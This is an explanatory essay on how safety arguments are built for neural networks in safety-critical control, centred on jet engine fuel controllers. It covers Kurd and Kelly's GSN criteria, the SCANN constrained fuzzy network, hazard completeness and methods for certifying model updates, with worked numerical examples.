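Voting reduces the error rate from one in 100 to about one in 3,400. But suppose half of each network's errors occur in icing, because none of the training sets included it. All three networks are then wrong together on one input in 200, so the vote is wrong at least that often. In *Scientific Certification*, Rushby warned of this problem in conventional software, where separately designed programs often fail on the same inputs. One of the arguments he listed against building several versions is that the money would be better spent on one good design.

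Kurd and Kelly had a different objection, which would apply even if the errors were independent. They accepted that ensembles improved performance on test sets, but argued that developers still could not determine what function each member had learned. A low error rate does not show what kind of errors remain. In a fuel controller, the same number of errors could be harmless deviations of 1 per cent or sudden jumps that cause surge.

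An ensemble can still have a product-based argument if its members have one. If every member's fuel flow stays at or above 0.1, so does their average. Diversity adds nothing to this guarantee, which comes entirely from analysing the members.

Diversity can support a claim about how often a failure occurs. Habli and colleagues give the example of an air-to-air missile in which two differently built software components guard against premature launch. The failure target for this function is 2 in 100 million, and using two components allows each to meet a looser target. But Habli and colleagues found it problematic to put a precise figure on the looser target, which would depend on how often both components fail together.

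### What product evidence owes to the process

Product-based arguments also depend on how people work. The argument about the engine's flame assumes that competent engineers determined the 8 per cent limit, and that the engine contains the same weights that the analysts studied. Kurd and Kelly conceded that a safety case for a network might need to combine the two kinds of argument closely. Habli and colleagues point out that people make mistakes in formal proofs as well as in code, and propose attaching a process-based argument to each item of product evidence. For tests, that argument would show that the testers were independent of the designers and ran the tests on the final code. For a proof, it would show that the analysts were competent and that their mathematical model matched the running program.

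Despite this dependence, the two styles differ in how well an assessor can trace a mistake to its consequences. If someone loads the wrong weights into the engine, the formula for $y$ in the product-based argument is false, and the assessor can see that the floor of 0.1 no longer has support. The remedy is to compare the loaded weights with the analysed ones. In a purely process-based argument, the same mistake is one departure from procedure among many, and the assessor cannot tell which hazard it affects.

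A harder problem for the York position is that some important facts cannot be learned by examining the product. A network that scores 99 per cent on a test set may have been tested once, or it may be the best of 500 versions that the developers compared on that set. The score is less trustworthy in the second case, but only the development records can show which case applies. Nabney and colleagues reported that there were few useful tests, if any, for weaknesses in training data, so an assessor has to ask where the data came from and how they were selected.

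Product testing works better for simpler goods. Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford, in *On Software Certification*, use the baby walker as a model because its certification requires precisely defined tests with measurable outcomes. They want software certification to work the same way, with techniques designed for each field and sometimes for each product. Such outcomes are hard to define for a neural network because it lacks a full specification.

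KAN, a German body that deals with occupational safety in standards, describes principles from machinery safety under which a manufacturer should design a product so that hazards cannot arise, use protective equipment where that is not feasible, and warn users about the remaining risks. KAN's *Is product safety compatible with complex, artificial intelligence?* (2021) observes that the safety arguments proposed for AI mostly replace verifiable properties of the product with verifiable criteria for the process. It concludes that these criteria can approach the protection required by European product law only if they are first shown to be complete and reliable.

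Conventional software would also struggle to meet that demand, but aviation's software objectives have a long service record, and criteria for neural networks have nothing comparable. KAN's distinction is also less sharp than it appears, because its criteria include verification and monitoring during operation, which can both provide evidence about the product.

### How much confidence the evidence gives

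Most safety cases rely on several pieces of evidence, which are not straightforward to combine. Weaver and colleagues note that two items which each cover half of a claim may cover the same half. They recommend at least two independent items for every safety-critical claim, preferably based on different theories, such as a test and an analysis of the code. Even items based on different theories can fail together if they rely on the same incorrect data. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which concerns AI that acts through physical bodies, adds that the items may be valid under different conditions. For example, a proof might cover all temperatures while the tests took place only in summer.

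Some researchers try to calculate the overall confidence. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, do this for a network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. They divide their opinion of each claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. In testing, the network detected 2,334 cones and missed 106. The calculation adds 2 to the total to represent the lack of prior knowledge:

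$$\text{belief} = \frac{2334}{2442} \approx 0.956, \quad \text{disbelief} = \frac{106}{2442} \approx 0.043, \quad \text{uncertainty} = \frac{2}{2442} \approx 0.001$$

Herd and colleagues then add uncertainty by hand, because they may not know enough about the quality of the dataset. In simulated driving, confidence rises while the network's misses stay below a set limit and drops as soon as they exceed it. This goes beyond a fixed safety case, which stays the same even when the system starts to fail in service.

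The starting figure measures how often the network detects a cone, but the safety case must show that this is often enough. These results would leave almost no statistical doubt that the network met a requirement to detect 90 per cent of cones, or that it failed a requirement to detect 99 per cent, yet the calculated belief is 0.956 in both cases. The additional uncertainty about the dataset is a judgement about process, even though it becomes a number in an argument about the product.

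People who prepare real assurance cases tend to distrust such numbers. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 of them, recruited through the researchers' professional networks. The interviewees most commonly used peer review, checklists and "defeaters", which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, and preferred these to numerical methods. For the fuel network, a defeater might be that the 8 per cent limit came from tests at sea level and may be too low at high altitude. Diemert and colleagues also recount Graydon and Holloway's attempt to reproduce the worked examples in several papers on confidence assessment. They had little success, or found the results implausible, and concluded that numerical methods need more validation before anyone uses them to decide whether a critical system should enter service.

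## The claims a safety argument for a network must establish

In Kurd and Kelly's GSN diagram, the top goal (G1) is that the neural network is acceptably safe for its function, and four safety criteria (G2 to G5) support it. Each criterion carries a diamond, the GSN symbol for a goal that still needs argument and evidence, so the diagram is a template for developers to fill in. *Developing artificial neural networks for safety critical systems* (Kurd, Kelly and Austin, 2007) rewords the criteria slightly and lists the faults and failure modes that belong to each.

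Three contexts qualify G1. C1 identifies the type of network, and C2 limits its use to problems for which conventional software is unsuitable. C3 explains "acceptably safe" in terms of the criteria. Read literally, the 2003 version of C3 makes G1 follow from G2–G5 by definition, so a network could count as acceptably safe and still be dangerous in a way the criteria omit. The 2007 version refers instead to how developers satisfy the criteria, and favours analysis of the network's inner workings. An assessor needs G1 to mean that the risk of harm is acceptable, and with that meaning the step from the criteria to G1 needs its own justification.

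### What each criterion requires

| Criterion | Faults | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| G2: the input–output function is safely mapped | Wrong parameter value; unsuitable topology (number and arrangement of neurons); neuron active when it should not be, or the reverse; missing or misplaced connection | Undesired, possibly hazardous output for a valid input; output that jumps over a series of inputs |
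| G3: observable behaviour is predictable and repeatable | Learning changes a weight and makes a safe output hazardous; an added neuron exceeds the memory; internal changes slow the response; the learning method cannot learn the examples | Hazardous output where the output used to be safe; memory overflow; late answer; training that does not finish in time |
| G4: the network tolerates faults in its inputs | Input outside the valid region | Hazardous output; output missing or outside its safe region |
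| G5: the network does not create hazardous outputs | Any fault in the network, wherever it lies | Same as for G4 |

In 2003, G2 required the network's function to be mapped "correctly", meaning that it matched the target function. But a network can perfectly match a dangerous target, for example when the training data came from an engine tuned too close to surge. The later wording replaced "correctly" with "safely", which requires developers to control the hazards of whatever function the network has learned. Under this wording, a harmless error of 1 per cent in the fuel flow no longer violates G2. Kurd and Kelly wanted analysis of the neurons and weights as evidence for G2, and they considered black-box methods such as sensitivity analysis insufficient. The earlier example of the altered fuel network, with a weight of 20 where 2 would be safe, has a G2 fault, and the resulting jump in fuel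 flow is a G2 failure mode.

G3 concerns learning. "Observable behaviour" means the network's outputs for its inputs, so the weights may change. "Repeatable" means that a valid output must not become flawed. Outputs may still change, since the network could not learn if they all had to stay the same. For example, a fuel controller may learn to output 0.8 where it used to output 1.0, provided that a correct output of 0.55 for another input doesn't become flawed. Kurd and Kelly suggested arguing for G3 by showing that learning stays within limits derived from hazard analysis.

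The memory and timing faults matter mainly for networks that add neurons as they learn. If a controller has to issue a command every 0.1 seconds, and the network grows until each answer takes 0.12 seconds, its commands arrive late even if they are correct. Freezing the network before service prevents both this growth and forgetting. A frozen network's answers can still become unsafe as the engine wears, because a fuel flow that suits a new engine may be too much for a worn one. This problem falls under G2 because the network has not changed.

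Kurd and Kelly treated G4 as optional, since some applications can guarantee sound inputs. If the network learns in service, a bad input can damage its weights as well as its current output. The evidence might show that the system detects and suppresses bad inputs, or that the output and weights stay safe despite them. One possible design is a gating network, which accepts data only from a validated region of the input space.

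Context C6 defines a faulty input as one outside the specified set, which is too narrow. Suppose the thrust demand is 0.6 and the air temperature is 0.4, but the temperature sensor has stuck at 0.2. The original fuel network then gives a flow of 0.85, when 0.55 would be right. A temperature of 0.2 is valid, so by this definition there is no fault for the network to tolerate. Detecting the error requires information the network does not have, such as a reading from another sensor.

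G5 concerns only the output and applies whether or not the input is sound. For this goal, Kurd and Kelly accepted black-box solutions, such as output bounds and monitors. Context C7 defines a hazardous output as one "outside a specified set or target function". Being outside a specified set and being outside a target function are very different criteria.

### Partial but safe

Engineers who cannot fully specify the desired function usually cannot prove that a network has learned all of it. Context C4 of G2 allows the network to represent only part of the target function, provided that the developers have identified and dealt with every hazard of that part. Kurd, Kelly and Austin called this approach "partial-but-safe" and thought it could be a basis for certification.

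Suppose the fuel controller should handle air temperatures from 0 to 1 on its scale, but the engineers have good data and a finished hazard analysis only up to 0.7. They could seek approval for the network up to 0.7 and use a conventional table of fuel flows in hotter air. They would need to show that none of the network's flows up to 0.7 causes a hazard, but not that every flow is the best one.

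This replaces a complete specification with a complete list of hazards, which is usually much shorter.

The approach works best where the network can safely give no output. A network that sorts medical scans can pass an unfamiliar one to a doctor. But a fuel valve is always in some position, so something has to control it when the temperature reaches 0.71. The developers have to show that the system detects when it leaves the approved region, that the table is safe there, and that switching between the network and the table is safe. If the network gives 0.80 at the boundary and the table gives 0.65, crossing it changes the flow by 15 per cent of full scale. A temperature that hovers around 0.7 would make the flow swing back and forth, even though the network and the table are each smooth on their own side.

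The approved part could also be so small that the network is of little use. The only criterion that prevents this is C2, which requires the network to offer something conventional software cannot.

### A controller stuck at a permitted value

To see whether G2 to G5 together support G1, suppose that a fault in training has set both output weights of the fuel network to zero and the final bias to 0.4:

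$$y = 0 \times h_1 + 0 \times h_2 + 0.4 = 0.4$$

The network now commands a flow of 0.4 whatever its inputs. On the approach to an airport, with a thrust demand of 0.6 and a temperature of 0.5, this happens to be the correct flow. Then the pilot abandons the landing and raises the demand to 0.8. The original network would increase the flow to 1.0, but this one stays at 0.4, and the aircraft may not be able to climb away.

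The stuck network passes most of the criteria. Its output is constant, so it is fully predictable and repeatable (G3), and faulty inputs cannot change it (G4). The network also meets the limits that protect the engine's flame, because neither output weight is negative and the bias is above 0.08.

Whether G5 holds depends on how C7 defines a hazardous output. If a hazardous output is one outside a specified set, such as flows from 0.08 to 1, the stuck network satisfies G5. If it is one that departs from the target function, the network fails G5, but G5 then largely repeats G2.

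So G2 has to exclude the stuck controller. G2's first failure mode covers this case, since the input is valid and the output is undesired and could lead to a hazard. C4 should not exempt the controller, even though its output matches the target wherever the right flow is 0.4, because the engineers have to choose the approved region beforehand and deal with the hazards throughout it.

The *STPA Handbook*, a guide to the hazard analysis method System-Theoretic Process Analysis, defines an unsafe control action as one that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and worst-case environment. If a command were always unsafe, engineers would never include it in the design. This definition helps explain why output bounds cannot rule out every unsafe command. A fixed bound can remove flows that are dangerous in every situation, but a flow of 0.4 is dangerous only in some. To exclude it in those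 situations, the argument has to relate the network's output to its input.

Stuck controls are a recognised danger in aviation. The FAA's *Safety Assessment of Powerplant Installations* (2024) lists "thrust fail fixed" among the failure conditions of engine controls. The guidance also warns that a small, undetected loss of thrust that persists from the moment the crew sets take-off power could affect stopping distance and obstacle clearance more than the complete, detected failure of one engine at the speed where the crew must decide whether to stop.

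The output can also freeze when the network is sound, for example if the surrounding program hangs and keeps sending the valve the last command. The network's mapping is still safe, so G2 holds. Late answers are a failure mode under G3, but Kurd, Kelly and Austin attribute them to changes inside the network. Missing outputs are a failure mode under G5, but the valve is still receiving a command. Kurd and colleagues later named "omission", the failure to give an output when one is due, as a failure mode common to all controllers. This covers the frozen program only if an output counts as missing when it doesn't respond to the current input. Otherwise, a separate safety argument for the computer must address the freeze.

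The stuck controller also shows how to judge evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, recommend comparing the chance $p$ of seeing the evidence if a claim is true with the chance $q$ of seeing it if the claim is false. One measure they discuss is

$$\frac{p - q}{p + q}$$

Suppose the claim is that the fuel flow follows the pilot's demand, and the alternative is that it has stuck at 0.4. A stuck controller is certain to produce a record of 10,000 commands all within the permitted range, and a working one is nearly certain to. The measure is therefore close to zero, and the record is almost worthless as evidence for this claim. Suppose instead that a tester raises the demand and sees the flow rise. If the chance of seeing this is 0.99 with a working controller and 0.01 with a stuck one, where the tester would have to misread the instrument, the measure is 0.98. Bloomfield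 and Rushby do not generally advise putting numbers on such judgements, but they think even asking the question informally helps.

### Whether the criteria are complete

Kurd, Kelly and Austin defended the criteria by trying to identify every type of fault in a network and every type of failure it could cause, and assigning each to a criterion. Their paper gives only a summary and refers to an internal York report from 2002 for the full list. They accepted that particular types of network might have new kinds of fault, for which developers should add a criterion. The criteria are therefore complete at most for the type of network identified in C1.

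The claim is fairly strong for faults inside a fixed network. Such a network is an arrangement of parameters, connections and activation functions, and the faults under G2 cover all of these. A gap in the training data is not listed there, but it shows up as wrong parameter values.

The failure modes are complete in the less useful sense that any hazardous output counts as a failure under G5. To apply G5, engineers must identify hazardous outputs from a list of hazards for the whole system, and nothing in G2 to G5 shows that this list is complete.

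Suppose the hazard list for the fuel controller includes surge and loss of flame but omits overheating of the turbine blades. The engineers prove that the flow never falls below 0.08 and never rises fast enough to cause surge. In service, the network holds the flow at 1.0 for ten minutes and a blade fails, even though both proofs are correct. G2 and G5 both forbid hazardous behaviour, but engineers interpret them using the same list, so a hazard missing from it undermines both.

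Bloomfield and Rushby would write the gap into the argument as an explicit "side claim". They hold that an argument that works through a list of hazards is conclusive only with evidence that the list is complete and that dealing with each hazard separately deals with them all together. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the same technique to an emergency procedure for taking down a dangerous AI system. Claims about three separate activities support the conclusion only with a side claim that the activities follow one another without delay. Stating the side claim shows reviewers what to question.

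The side claim that hazards can be dealt with separately is doubtful for an engine. Kurd and colleagues pointed out that engineers cannot consider each adaptive controller in isolation. A fuel flow that is safe with the exhaust nozzle open may be unsafe with it partly closed, so two controllers that each satisfy their own criteria could together cause surge.

They also found that a complete list of hazards would not be enough to keep fixed limits valid. Limits that engineers set before service can become wrong at once when conditions change unexpectedly, such as when avoiding a collision becomes more urgent than keeping a wide surge margin. They considered it impractical to work out such detailed limits for controllers with several inputs. They proposed adjusting the limits in flight according to the current risks, but the safety argument for this approach still requires a "known and intentionally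 complete list of hazards". The argument covers unexpected conditions that analysts can foresee, such as severe overheating of the blades in a well-maintained engine, but not hazards that nobody has thought of.

A safety case can miss even obvious hazards. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recounts his inquiry into the loss of a British military aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. Leaking fuel caught fire on a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had been declared safe in its safety case, although 40 per cent of the risks, including the fatal one, had no proper mitigation. Haddon-Cave repeats Kelly's warning about GSN diagrams in which the only support for the claim that all identified hazards are acceptably mitigated is a reference to a hazard log, when the real argument is less straightforward. The engineers and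 aircrew at the aircraft's base had no part in preparing the safety case, and he recommended giving such people a major role.

Analysts can also look for missing hazards by starting from the commands. The *STPA Handbook* lists four ways a command can be unsafe: the controller fails to give it, gives it when it should not, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or stops it too soon. For the fuel controller, the last category includes "maximum flow for too long". Every unsafe command should trace to a listed hazard. This one traces to neither surge nor loss of flame, so the analysts would ask what else it could damage. The handbook calls the four categories "provably complete", but analysts still have to recognise that holding maximum flow is dangerous. The FAA describes its list of engine failure conditions as "by no means complete", even after decades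 of experience with jet engines.

When analysts decide that a possible hazard does not matter, they should record why. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording the reasons and assumptions behind each decision to dismiss a doubt about a safety argument, so that reviewers can reconsider the decision if circumstances change. For example, engineers might dismiss turbine blade overheating because pilots never hold full thrust for more than five minutes. That reason would no longer apply if the airline using the engines began flying from a hot, high airport where the climb takes longer.

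## A network that learns only within safety limits

The York researchers wanted a network to keep learning in service without invalidating its safety argument, so they looked for a kind of network whose knowledge people could read as rules. Hazard analysis of those rules would then give limits on how far learning could change them.

### Rules that go into a network and come out again

A hybrid neural network stores if-then rules in its weights. Experts supply the first rules, and a translation algorithm turns each one into neurons and weights. Training adjusts the weights to fit data, and another algorithm converts the adjusted weights back into rules.

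One established design that the York researchers adapted is the knowledge-based artificial neural network (KBANN), whose rules use conditions that are either true or false. Suppose an expert gives this rule for a jet engine: if the thrust demand is rising quickly and the surge margin is low, hold the fuel flow steady. Each condition becomes an input that is 1 when true and 0 when false. The rule becomes a neuron with a weight of 4 on each input and a bias of −6. Its activation function is an S-shaped curve that turns any sum $s$ into a number between 0 and 1:

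$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

When both conditions are true, the sum is 2 and the neuron gives 0.88, which counts as true. When only one is true, the sum is −2 and the neuron gives 0.12, which counts as false. The neuron therefore follows the expert's rule before any training.

Suppose training changes the weight for rising demand to 6.5 and the weight for low surge margin to 1. Rising demand alone then gives a sum of 0.5 and an output of 0.62, so the neuron switches on even when the surge margin is not low. The extracted rule becomes "if the thrust demand is rising quickly, hold the fuel flow steady". Few engineers would see the danger from the weights alone, but anyone who knows engines can see that this rule would stop the engine responding when the pilot asks for thrust.

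Extracting rules from the network loses some information. Outputs of 0.62 and 0.88 both become "true" in a rule, although 0.62 is ambiguous and the next layer of the network treats the two values differently. A hazard analysis of the extracted rules applies to the network only as far as the rules reproduce its outputs. The York group's later design largely avoids this problem by using fuzzy rules, which contain the same numbers the network calculates with.

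### The W-shaped lifecycle

In 2003, Kurd and Kelly complained that many development lifecycles for neural networks made no provision for hazard analysis. They proposed their own in the same year, and later called it the Safety Lifecycle for Artificial Neural Networks (SLANN). The diagram of it has the shape of a W. Work on rules is at the top, neural learning is at the bottom, and translation between the two is in the middle. A project goes down to the learning level twice and comes back up twice. (EASA's W-shaped process for machine learning is a separate scheme.)

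In the first stage, at the top, the developers write down requirements, which they accept will be incomplete, and experts turn their knowledge into rules. For a fuel controller, these might include "if the thrust demand is low, set the fuel flow to about 20 per cent" and "if it is high, set the flow to about 60 per cent". In preliminary hazard identification, analysts treat the controller as a black box and ask what harm it could do, such as causing surge or starving the flame. In functional hazard analysis, they ask how each rule could lead to one of those hazards. They may add a rule to prevent a hazard, or mark a critical rule for extra training data.

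The developers then insert the rules into a network and begin dynamic learning, in which training can change the existing rules and add neurons that represent new ones. Between rounds of training, analysts extract the rules and check them for hazards, a step called preliminary system safety assessment. Suppose a few faulty recordings have led the network to add the rule "if the thrust demand is medium, set the flow to 70 per cent". The analysts can see that the flow would fall as the pilot moved the lever from medium to high. They can correct the rule by hand or collect better data for medium thrust and train again.

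When the rules are good enough, the project returns to the top of the W for a second functional hazard analysis. This time the analysts ask how each rule might change in service and which changes could cause a hazard. With KBANN rules, they consider what happens if learning adds, removes or reverses a condition. With fuzzy rules, they work out how much each number can safely change. They turn the results into limits on the network's parameters.

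The developers insert the rules again, together with these limits. From then on, the network can only do static learning, which means its numbers can change within the limits but it cannot add rules or neurons. This learning continues in service. Engineers can still extract the rules at any time, for example to find out how the engine has changed.

Fixing the network's structure before service prevents the memory overflow and late answers listed under criterion G3. It also lets people inspect the results of open-ended learning before anyone relies on them. But the network can't then learn a new kind of response in service, however much data it receives.

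The second hazard analysis has to cover every combination of changes that the limits allow. That is hard with true-or-false rules. If a rule has three conditions, and learning can keep, remove or reverse each one, the rule has 27 possible versions. Ten such rules have about 200 trillion combinations. Numerical limits are easier to analyze because a short calculation can cover every value between them.

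### Fuzzy rules and the constrained network

Kurd and Kelly (2007), in *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems*, added constraints derived from hazard analysis to an existing network, the fuzzy self-organising map. They named the result the Safety Critical Artificial Neural Network (SCANN). It approximates non-linear functions, and they intended it for highly critical roles.

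In an ordinary self-organising map, each neuron comes to represent one region of the input data. The fuzzy version replaces each neuron with a fuzzy rule, which uses labels such as "low" and "high" that can apply partly. A membership function gives the degree to which a label applies, from 0 to 1. For example, a thrust demand of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 might be "low" to degree 0.7 and "high" to degree 0.3.

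Several rules can then apply at once. A common way to combine them is a weighted average, in which $w_i$ is the degree to which rule $i$ applies and $s_i$ is the output that the rule recommends:

$$y = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

This formula makes some safety properties easy to prove. No degree is negative, so the output is never below the lowest rule output or above the highest. If every rule output stays between two limits, so does the network's output, for every input to which at least one rule applies.

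To guarantee more than that, engineers must also constrain the membership functions. The functions must cover the whole input range, because if no rule applies to an input, both sums are zero and the formula gives no answer. Their peaks must also stay apart. Suppose "low" peaks at 0 and "high" peaks at 1, and learning moves the second peak to 0.3. The output now rises by the same amount over three tenths of the input range, so the graph is more than three times as steep. Even with sound limits on the rule outputs, letting the peaks move freely could produce the jumps that cause surge.

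Kurd and colleagues later described SCANN's constraints as functional safety barriers, which permit an action only when certain preconditions hold. For example, a barrier might permit a change to a rule only if the new value lies within its limits.

### A worked example

The following two-rule fuel controller is an illustration with invented numbers. Its input $n$ is the thrust demand, from 0 to 1, and its output $y$ is the fuel flow as a percentage of full scale. The first rule gives a flow of $a$ when the demand is low, and the second gives a flow of $b$ when it is high. "Low" applies to degree $1-n$ and "high" to degree $n$. These degrees always add up to 1, so the weighted average is

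$$y = (1-n)\,a + n\,b$$

Learning can change $a$ and $b$, but hazard analysis has limited $a$ to between 15 and 25 and $b$ to between 55 and 65. At half thrust, the flow is the average of the two:

$$\frac{15+55}{2} = 35 \quad\le\quad y \quad\le\quad \frac{25+65}{2} = 45$$

The graph is a straight line with slope $b-a$. This is smallest when $b$ is at its lowest limit and $a$ at its highest, and largest in the opposite case:

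$$55-25 = 30 \quad\le\quad b-a \quad\le\quad 65-15 = 50$$

The same reasoning gives limits on the flow at every thrust demand:

$$15+40n \quad\le\quad y \quad\le\quad 25+40n$$

So the graph always lies in a sloping band 10 percentage points high. These calculations hold for any training data and any learning algorithm, as long as the program enforces the limits on $a$ and $b$.

| Failure mode | Why it cannot occur for a demand between 0 and 1 |
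|---|---|
| Flow outside its safe range | The flow stays between 15 and 65 per cent |
| Flow that jumps after a small change in demand | A rise in demand from 0.80 to 0.81 adds at most 0.5 percentage points |
| Flow that ignores the demand | The slope is at least 30, so the flow always rises with the demand |
| No output | At least one rule applies to every demand |
| Learning that turns a safe flow into a hazardous one | The flow stays within the band, if hazard analysis has shown the whole band to be safe |

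The third row rules out the stuck controller described earlier. This network could give a constant flow of 40 per cent only if $a$ and $b$ were both 40, which the limits forbid.

Suppose the network starts with $a = 20$ and $b = 60$, giving a flow of 40 at half thrust. As the engine wears, the correct flow at half thrust rises to 43. Both rules apply equally at half thrust, so ordinary training raises both numbers by the same amount, to 23 and 63, which brings the flow to 43. This also raises the flow at zero thrust from 20 to 23, although no data from zero thrust supported this change. A constrained network still has such side effects, but in this example they cannot take the flow outside the band.

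If the right flow had become 48, training would have moved the numbers to 28 and 68. The limits stop them at 25 and 65, so the flow stays at 45, and more data from half thrust will not correct it. Kurd and Kelly warned at the start of their work that limits which make a safety argument possible could also over-constrain the network's performance. Wider limits would help only if the analysts could show that they were safe.

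The guarantee also needs some protection around the network. A broken sensor that reports a demand of 1.5 could produce a flow of 90 per cent:

$$-0.5 \times 15 + 1.5 \times 65 = 90$$

Capping demand at 1 would prevent this. The slope limit also restricts only how much the flow changes with demand, whereas surge depends on how quickly the flow rises over time. With a slope of 50, demand must rise by no more than 0.1 in a tenth of a second to keep the flow from rising by more than 5 percentage points in that time. Even if the pilot's lever is still, a single learning step that moved $a$ from 15 to 25 would immediately raise the flow at zero thrust by 10 percentage points. The designer must therefore also limit the size of each learning step.

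### The jet engine study

Real engine controllers contain simple functions of this kind. *Fuzzy Scheduling Control of a Gas Turbine Aero-Engine* (Chipperfield, Bica and Fleming, 2002) describes the control of the Rolls-Royce Spey, a civil and military engine. The pilot's lever sets the demanded speed of the high-pressure shaft, and the controller compares this with the measured speed and adjusts the fuel. It also limits how fast the demanded speed can change, to keep the engine from accelerating too hard.

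The engine has movable vanes at its air inlet. Below 78 per cent of full shaft speed, the controller holds them at one end of their travel, and above 91 per cent it holds them at the other. Between those speeds, it moves them in proportion to the speed. If $n$ measures how far the speed has risen from 78 towards 91 per cent, the vane angle follows the formula in the worked example, with $a$ and $b$ as the angles at the two ends.

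Because an engine behaves differently at idle and at full power, the controller also has tables that specify how strongly to react at each speed. Chipperfield and colleagues replaced these tables and the vane schedule with fuzzy rules. Eighteen rules were enough for all five schedules, with two to four in each. They tuned the rules during design, on a computer model of the engine, using a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates found so far. The York researchers wanted the tuning to continue in service.

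In 2005, Kurd and Kelly tried SCANN on gas-turbine control, following the whole safety lifecycle. They reported that the network could adapt to changes such as engine wear, and that this made it more cost-efficient than conventional approaches. Their results came from an engine model and a SCANN simulation tool, so they are evidence that the method can be followed from start to finish on a realistic problem, but they provide little evidence of how it would perform in an engine with real sensors and years of wear.

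The benefit of learning also depends on which part of the controller learns. Chipperfield and colleagues point out that conventional fuel control already compensates for ageing, because it adjusts the fuel until the measured shaft speed is right. A learning network therefore has less to add to fuel control than to control of the inlet vanes, whose angle follows a fixed schedule with no such correction.

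Limits on the controller's function do not by themselves show that the engine will settle at a steady speed. An engine takes time to respond, so a controller that reacts too strongly can add fuel, overshoot the target speed, cut the fuel too far and repeat the cycle, even if every fuel command stays within its permitted band. Chipperfield and colleagues noted that fuzzy control in general lacked stability guarantees, a serious drawback for aircraft certification. A SCANN's slope limit would help prove stability because it limits how strongly the controller reacts, but the proof would also need a model of the engine.

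### Deriving limits for several inputs

In 2009, Kurd and colleagues raised two doubts about fixed limits: that they are impractical to derive for several inputs, and that unexpected conditions can make them wrong. Both doubts apply to SCANN.

The first problem comes from the number of rules. Suppose a fuel controller has four inputs, such as shaft speed, air temperature, altitude and airspeed, and each has five labels from "very low" to "very high". If every combination of labels has its own rule, the controller needs

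$$5^4 = 625 \text{ rules}$$

Each rule output needs a lower and an upper limit, for a total of 1,250 limits. To prevent jumps, analysts must also check all 2,000 pairs of neighbouring rules, which are rules that differ by one step in one input.

At ten minutes per rule, an analyst would need about 104 hours to review 625 rules, which is feasible for an aircraft engine programme. With six inputs there would be 15,625 rules, and reviewing them would take more than a year. Knowing what the limits should be is harder still. Someone has to decide, for example, which fuel flows are safe when the shaft speed is high, the air very cold, the altitude low and the airspeed medium, and there may be no test data for that combination.

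Computers can now find limits of this kind for some networks. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) look for the largest region of parameter values within which a network is certain to meet a requirement. In the two-rule controller, each choice of $a$ and $b$ is a point on a plane. Suppose the flow at half thrust must be between 35 and 45, and the slope between 30 and 50. The points that meet both requirements form a diamond centred on $a = 20$, $b = 60$. The largest upright rectangle inside the diamond has $a$ between 15 and 25 and $b$ between 55 and 65, which are the limits in the example.

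The rectangle covers only half of the diamond, so these simple limits exclude some controllers that meet both requirements. With $a = 20$ and $b = 69$, for instance, the flow at half thrust is 44.5 and the slope is 49, which are both acceptable, but $b$ exceeds its limit of 65. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues can use boxes, which have one range for each parameter, or zonotopes, which can have slanting sides. A zonotope would fit this diamond exactly.

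A practical network has too many parameters to find the largest region exactly. The method therefore starts from the trained network and alternates between enlarging a region and penalising it when the calculated worst case breaks the requirement. Once a region is certified, any learning algorithm can propose a change to the parameters. If the change would take them outside the region, the program moves them back inside it, as the limits in the example moved 28 and 68 back to 25 and 65.

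The guarantee differs from SCANN's in an important way. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call a region $T$ safe if every parameter setting $\theta'$ in it satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\theta',x,y)\big] \le \delta$$

Here $\phi$ is the network's error score on an input $x$ with correct answer $y$, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data the network is supposed to handle, and $\delta$ is the highest average score allowed. In the experiments the score is one minus the accuracy, so a $\delta$ of 0.05 would guarantee at least 95 per cent accuracy on an earlier task. But the errors that this allows could all fall in icing conditions, whereas the limits in the worked example apply to every thrust demand. The average must also be estimated from a finite sample, so there is a small chance that the guarantee is wrong.

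The largest region is not always the most useful, because it may allow changes that don't help with new data. A network that learns several tasks in turn must stay where all their regions overlap, and this overlap can only shrink with each new task. Even so, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' method matched or beat conventional ways of preventing forgetting. The test tasks included recognising images and detecting hate speech, but none involved controlling a machine.

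*SafeAdapt* (2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a way of acting, called a policy, from rewards. The method collects examples of safe behaviour from an existing policy, calculates a region of parameters that preserves that behaviour, and clips each later update back into the region. The proof covers safety in the original task. For an engine controller, this would guarantee that the controller remained safe in a new engine after adapting to a worn one. Showing that it was also safe in the worn engine would need a separate argument.

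### Changing the limits in flight

The second doubt, that correct limits can become wrong, would remain even if a computer could derive all the limits perfectly. In the worked example, fuel flow is capped at 65 per cent. That cap may sensibly protect against surge in normal flight, but it could limit thrust too much in the collision emergency described earlier. After a sudden loss of blade material, even 65 per cent could be too high.

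Kurd and colleagues called their remedy of adjusting the limits in flight "dynamic risk management" and described three software layers for it. The lowest layer contains the learning controllers, such as separate SCANNs for fuel, inlet vanes and exhaust nozzle. The top layer identifies the most important risks and searches for suitable new controller settings. The middle layer installs those settings and requests a new plan when the assumptions behind the old one no longer hold.

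When a collision is imminent, the top layer sets a safety policy, a set of goals for the controllers. Here the policy is to maximise thrust while accepting a much smaller surge margin than usual. A genetic algorithm then searches for rules for the fuel and vane controllers together, because rules that are safe for each controller separately could conflict. To save time, it starts from solutions that engineers prepared for similar emergencies. A model of the engine predicts each candidate's effect, and a test called a safety discriminator rejects those whose predicted risks are too high. The system also predicts how long the policy will remain valid, for instance until the hot turbine blades are likely to fail.

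Installing the winning rules is itself risky. If the old rules command a flow of 60 per cent and the new ones 80, switching immediately would cause the kind of jump that the original limits were meant to prevent. Kurd and colleagues suggested functions that smooth the change. The change has to be slow enough to protect the engine but fast enough for the aircraft to avoid the collision.

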